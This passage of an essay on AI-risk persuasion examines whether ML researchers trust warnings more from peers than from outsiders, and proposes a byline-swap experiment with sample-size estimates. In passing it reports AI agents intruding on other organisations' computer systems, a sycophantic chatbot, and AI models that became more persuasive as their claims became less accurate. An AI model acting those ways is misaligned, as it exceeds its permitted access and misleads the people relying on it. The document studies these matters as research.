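In 2022, a long argument for AI catastrophe that an ML researcher read was quite likely written by a philosopher or a foundation analyst. By 2026, many of the warnings came from people who build AI systems. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Schulman, whose essay was in the pilot study.

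These signatures are themselves a response, because each signatory publicly endorsed an AI risk claim where colleagues and employers could see it. But the number of signatures is weak evidence of what share of researchers agree, since others may have declined or never seen the statement, and not all employees of AI companies are researchers. The signatories also asked only that the US government support the development of tools for deliberately slowing AI progress, which someone can endorse without wanting to slow down now.

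In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years training models there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his public post, in which he said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted this was "not a marketing stunt" and said executives soften their language in public. He evidently expected readers to suspect a company's motives for warning about its own product, and his resignation had removed one reason for that suspicion.

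Others at AI companies then gave warnings. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists higher estimates, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimated 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

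These statements are not entirely independent evidence, because many of the speakers have worked together and Coxon's post prompted some of them to speak. But a colleague's resignation may only have led them to say publicly what they had already concluded for themselves, in which case their agreement would be stronger evidence.

Later that month, Hinton, Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic warned in a paper that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

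Outsiders have also continued their criticism. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) appeared six days before the Axios report. An ML researcher could have read about employees' own doubts and an outside group's accusation in the same week. Comparing her reactions wouldn't isolate the effect of the messenger, because admitting that a model may be unsafe and condemning a company as reckless are different claims.

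Nobody appears to have measured how ML researchers responded to any of these warnings. Coxon's post had 24 million views within two days, but view counts don't show who read it or whether they believed him. The closest thing to a measurement is a survey of AI researchers that Sandle (2026) describes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

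That majority resembles public opinion, but it is hard to compare with the earlier surveys, which asked about probabilities rather than slowing down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently.

Even if ML researchers have become more worried since 2023, their peers' warnings may not be the reason. In the months before Hendrix wrote, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' computer systems. An ML researcher who changed her mind in 2026 could have done so because of what Coxon or Hinton said, or because she read the incident reports herself.

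## What the research predicts for peers and outsiders, and its limits

Suppose four people each publish the same essay arguing that advanced AI could escape human control: a prominent ML researcher, a little-known ML researcher, an expert in another field who has learned machine learning, and an outsider with no relevant credentials. Each row of the table shows how ML researchers would be expected to receive the essay if only that row's mechanism were at work. These predictions are based on research on other audiences.

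| Mechanism | Prominent ML researcher | Little-known ML researcher | Outside expert who has learned ML | Outsider without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source credibility | Very well | Well | Well | Badly |
| Status bias | Very well | No advantage | No advantage, unless famous | No advantage |
| Close reading of a clearly strong argument | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| Intergroup sensitivity effect | Well | Well | Badly | Badly |
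| Identity-protective cognition | Less badly | Less badly | Badly | Badly |
| Unbiased updating under Bayes' rule | Well | Well | Well | On the argument alone |
| Do the predictions agree? | Yes: first or joint first | Mostly | No | Yes: last or joint last |

Identity-protective cognition makes readers resist the conclusion no matter who states it. A peer's name may reduce that resistance, as an advocate with familiar values did in the HPV experiment.

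### Where the predictions conflict

The rows differ most on the outside expert. If readers mainly doubt that she understands the systems, studying machine learning should help her remove that doubt. But Australians were just as defensive towards foreign critics who had lived among them for years as towards those who hadn't, because they doubted the critics' motives.

Which doubt matters more probably depends on what the essay says. Her technical knowledge should help her more if she argues that a certain training method can produce deceptive models than if she accuses ML researchers of endangering everyone.

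The findings also conflict on whether a strong argument removes the gap in persuasiveness between speakers. Students facing a proposed exam found strong arguments for it equally persuasive from a high school class and a Carnegie commission. Yet in experiments on criticism of a group, better arguments helped critics from inside the group but did little for outsiders. The exam proposal didn't criticise students, which may explain the difference. If so, an outsider could close much of the gap with a strong argument that readers take as a technical finding, but not with one they take as an accusation.

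Even that is uncertain, because many arguments about future AI are ambiguous enough that the author's name can sway careful readers, and people may not read an unfamiliar author at all.

### An experiment to test the predictions

An experimenter could settle much of this by randomly assigning participants to read the same essay with one of the four authors' names on it or with no name. Participants would estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after reading.

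The version without a name shows whether a peer's name helps or an outsider's name hurts. Its wording matters because Javdani and Chang's reminder to judge only the content may have made participants who saw no name more critical. Gallegos and colleagues used a more neutral introduction, telling participants only that the researchers had "collected a set of opinions about the topic".

A second essay, by the same authors, would make a benign claim, for example that a new training method will make models much cheaper to run. It should be about as surprising as the risk essay and about as hard to check. The experimenter could then calculate

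extra gap = (peer − outsider, risk essay) − (peer − outsider, benign essay)

where each term is an average change in belief, measured in SD. If the peer persuades readers by 0.3 SD more than the outsider on both essays, the extra gap is zero, and ML researchers simply trust outsiders less. If the peer's advantage is 0.3 on the risk essay and zero on the benign one, readers object to an outsider making this particular claim.

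If scientists resisted because they disliked the conclusion, the risk essay would change few minds whoever was named as the author, or if no one was. A weak argument would produce the same result, so the experimenter should first test both essays on scientists with no stake in AI, such as chemists, and revise them until they are equally convincing.

Each participant should read only one essay, even though having everyone read both would save money, because the first essay may change how they respond to the second. Participants who have just read an outsider's warning about extinction may distrust her on training costs, while those who read her on training costs first may trust her more on extinction. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that combining the two orders gives the right average effect only if the average carry-over is the same in both, which it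 probably wouldn't be here.

The experimenter also has to ask ML researchers for their views on AI, not only their opinion of the author, because they could rate an outsider poorly and still move as far towards her conclusion as towards a colleague's. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Explicit warnings about this made the chatbot seem less objective but had little effect on how far its advice influenced them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

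Even a clear extra gap wouldn't prove bias, because readers may have good reason to think outsiders know less about AI risk than about training costs. Adding Little and Nunnari's order test would help separate the two explanations.

### Putting a name on somebody else's words

The simplest way to run an author swap is to attribute a text falsely to a well-known scientist. Hovland and Weiss used some booklets in which Oppenheimer supposedly argued that an atomic submarine was practicable and others in which he supposedly argued that it wasn't. An experimenter who did the same with Hinton would attribute opinions to him that he might reject, and the participants would be people who cite him and may know him.

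Experimenters usually reveal the deception at the end, but people who drop out early never hear the explanation, and those who hear it may keep the belief they formed. The damage could also spread further among ML researchers than among students, because ML researchers talk to each other. If some of them learned that a warning about AI was falsely attributed, they would have a reason to doubt the next genuine one.

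Inventing the authors avoids misrepresenting a real person, but it only works for a little-known researcher or an unknown philosopher, because participants must already have heard of the prominent researcher. Participants might also search for an invented name and find nothing.

Huber and colleagues found a better solution. Smith and Inoua had written their paper together, so naming either one was truthful, and the only deception was omitting the other. The same approach would work here if four suitable people agreed to write both essays together and to let each version name just one of them. The researchers could tell participants beforehand that some information would be withheld until the end. But it would be hard to find a prominent ML researcher and an outsider without credentials who sincerely agree on every sentence.

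### How many researchers it would take

Start with the simplest comparison, in which half of the participants see a peer's name on the risk essay, half see an outsider's, and everyone gives an opinion once. The number of people required is roughly

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where an arm is one of the randomly assigned groups and d is the true difference in SD. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist.

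Based on Javdani and Chang's study of economists, 0.25 SD seems a sensible difference to plan for. Detecting it takes about 250 people per arm, or 500 in total. The last column of the table assumes that participants give their opinion both before and after reading, and that the two answers have a correlation of 0.7.

| True difference (SD) | People per arm | Invitations for two arms at a 10% response rate | People per arm with before-and-after answers |
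|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 | 1,260 | 32 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 5,020 | 128 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 801 |

In Field's survey, 87 of 111 participants got past the reading. With the same dropout rate, the 0.25 SD comparison would need about 6,400 invitations instead of 5,000.

Field tested four texts, with about 22 people per arm. A survey of that size that asked for opinions only once would reliably detect only differences of about 0.84 SD or more, over three times the difference among the economists. Field asked twice, and with a correlation of 0.7 between the answers, the threshold falls to about 0.6 SD. His finding that no text clearly changed beliefs more than another is therefore compatible with differences large enough to matter.

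Asking participants for their opinion before they read a short text, as well as after, reduces the number of participants a study needs. People's opinions differ far more than the text changes them, and the first answer lets the researcher subtract most of that difference. The required number is multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two answers. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, estimated that asking beforehand cuts the number of participants by roughly 40% to 80%, and found no sign that it distorted the results.

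People who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to stay consistent. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by repeating six experiments with 13,163 American adults. Effects were consistently a little smaller when people answered twice. They still recommend asking twice for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the small loss in effect size.

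The extra gap is much harder to measure than a single difference because it compares two differences, each with its own error. Detecting an extra gap of 0.25 SD takes about 500 people in each of four groups, or 2,000 in total. At a 10% response rate, that means 20,000 invitations, about as many as AI Impacts sent to the whole field in 2023. Asking participants for their views both before and after reading would reduce that to about 10,000 invitations. Testing all five bylines on both essays would take still more people, so it would make sense to begin with one peer and one outsider.

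Even 0.25 SD may be optimistic for sceptical readers. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, 935 climate sceptics each read one newspaper article, either about climate change or about something else. The climate articles shifted their attitudes by 0.07 SD overall, although their sense of urgency rose by 0.23 SD. If a whole article moves people that little, changing the byline may move them less, unless the name repels them. Detecting a difference of 0.07 SD would take about 3,000 people per arm, more than the total number of ML researchers who answered the 2023 survey.

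### Captive audiences

Even a perfect result from this experiment would describe only people who read an essay because a researcher asked them to. Hovland wrote about this problem in 1959, after more than fifteen years of running such experiments. Irving Janis recounts in *Hovland, Carl I* that surveys seemed to show that mass communication influences very few people, whereas in experiments a single message influenced a third to a half of the audience.

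Hovland thought the experimental and survey findings could both be right. Experimenters typically used captive audiences and remote or unfamiliar issues, whereas the people in surveys had chosen what to read or watch and cared a great deal about the issues. ML researchers who come across an essay on AI risk in ordinary life are more like the people in surveys. An experiment would therefore probably overstate how much an essay persuades the field, because most of the field will never read it.

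A captive audience doesn't always exaggerate the effect, though. *News Framing and Preference-Based Reinforcement* compared people who chose their news coverage of the COVID-19 pandemic with people who had no choice. The coverage affected only those who chose it, reinforcing the views they already held. Making people read something they would have avoided may put them on the defensive. An ML researcher who picks up an outsider's essay out of curiosity could be more open to it than one who has to read it for a survey.

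People who choose to listen also differ in how much they already know. At the Harvard event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The two groups began with similar estimates, so the difference wasn't just because the experts started too high to go much higher. Ten people are too few to establish much, but a speaker who persuades newcomers can't assume the same effect on people who know the arguments.

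Experiments are also short. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reviewed a decade of persuasion experiments in one leading journal and found that the median participant saw the material for 101 seconds. ML researchers, by contrast, have heard about AI risk from many people for years. That repetition could persuade them much more than one essay does, or it could make them stop listening.

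Much of a single message's effect also fades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them. A month after a conversation, about 40% of its effect on opinions remained. Field didn't check whether his participants' opinions lasted, and he lists this as a limitation of his survey.

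Anonymous answers don't capture how much harder it is to change one's mind in public. A researcher who has told a journalist that AI extinction is science fiction can raise her estimate in a survey without anyone noticing, but signing an open letter would reveal that she had changed her mind. Soares reports that some members of Congress privately praised his book on AI extinction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that none of them was yet willing to endorse it publicly. An experiment could therefore detect a change in belief that has no visible effect on the field.

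Researchers who change their answers on a survey may not change the direction of their careers. In 1964 the social psychologist Leon Festinger read another psychologist's complaint that hardly anyone had studied whether a change of opinion leads to a change in behaviour. He assumed that such studies must exist, but he found little evidence of a link. The evidence for ML researchers is still no better. An experimenter would have to follow participants for a year or two to see what they work on, whom they supervise and which grants they apply for.

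Average effects are also a poor guide to what will work on one person or in one essay. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to state the conclusion explicitly. The typical choice made a difference of about 0.2 SD, and the version that was better on average could easily be worse in the next study, even when the researchers accounted for the conditions under which it was supposed to work. The review covered the form of messages, not who wrote them, but there is no obvious reason why the effect of the author would be more predictable. Someone preparing to talk to a particular colleague would learn more by asking what he finds implausible.

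### Persuasive arguments can be false

An experiment on messengers measures whether readers come to believe a claim, which doesn't show that the claim is right. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of this. They had 76,977 people talk with 19 AI models about 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

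Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It changed opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Participants seem to have responded more to the quantity of information than to its accuracy, which most of them couldn't check in a nine-minute chat.

This complicates the distinction Scott Alexander draws in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017) between methods of persuasion that work equally well for both sides and methods that favour whoever is right. He argues that rhetoric belongs to the first group and logical debate to the second. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes his qualification that this holds in ideal conditions, which may never occur. A list of factual claims favours the truth only if the audience can find out which of them are false.

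ML researchers can check many claims about today's models, so their agreement on those claims is some evidence that they are true. If an essay about future systems persuades many of them, that may only be because it is well written, whether the essay is alarming or reassuring.

### Should advocates choose messengers for effect?

Those who favour choosing messengers can point out that every argument has to come from someone. If ML researchers would ignore a sound argument from a philosopher but consider it from a colleague, asking a colleague to make it corrects their mistake, and deceives nobody as long as the colleague believes the argument. The same applies to choosing what to say first, as Hobbhahn did when he left discussion of extinction until later.

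Mentioning the opposing arguments can make a message both more persuasive and more informative. In Hovland's wartime research, as Janis describes it, soldiers who initially disagreed with a message were more persuaded when it included the opposing arguments, especially if they already knew good ones. ML researchers who are sceptical of AI risk also start out disagreeing and already know good opposing arguments.

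The opposing argument is that people notice when a message is calculated and distrust it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that advocates should say what they believe, "loudly and often". He thinks listeners notice embarrassment and find a mild proposal suspicious when it comes from someone who privately expects extinction. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to state the extinction threat openly, but they didn't, and the governor vetoed the bill.

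One of the drafters drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both views and so supports neither. He offers the reception of his book as better evidence. He and his co-author approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, so the evidence is weakest for the audience that matters here.

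Soares is open to using messengers. He suggests answering dismissive people by asking what they know that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers don't, and he asked a friend which endorsements of the book would impress people in Washington. He objects to hiding one's beliefs, but an advocate can be frank about those and still choose who speaks. However, appeals to famous names can unfairly pressure a listener. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* preferred statements that leave the other person free to disagree, because the speaker is then trusting the content to persuade.

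Choosing a messenger also changes how much his agreement counts as evidence. Suppose each ML researcher would endorse a warning with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't. An endorsement from a randomly chosen researcher then has a likelihood ratio of 3. But a campaigner who asks 30 researchers, each deciding independently, is almost certain to find at least one supporter if the danger is real, and has a 96% chance of finding one if it isn't. If she presents only that supporter, the likelihood ratio is about 1.04, and the endorsement should barely change her audience's beliefs about the danger.

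She can fix this and still use her best speaker by saying how many people she asked. She could have put the same famous researcher on stage whether nine of the 30 agreed or only three did. Nine would be strong evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 100, while three would be strong evidence against it, with a ratio of about 0.03.
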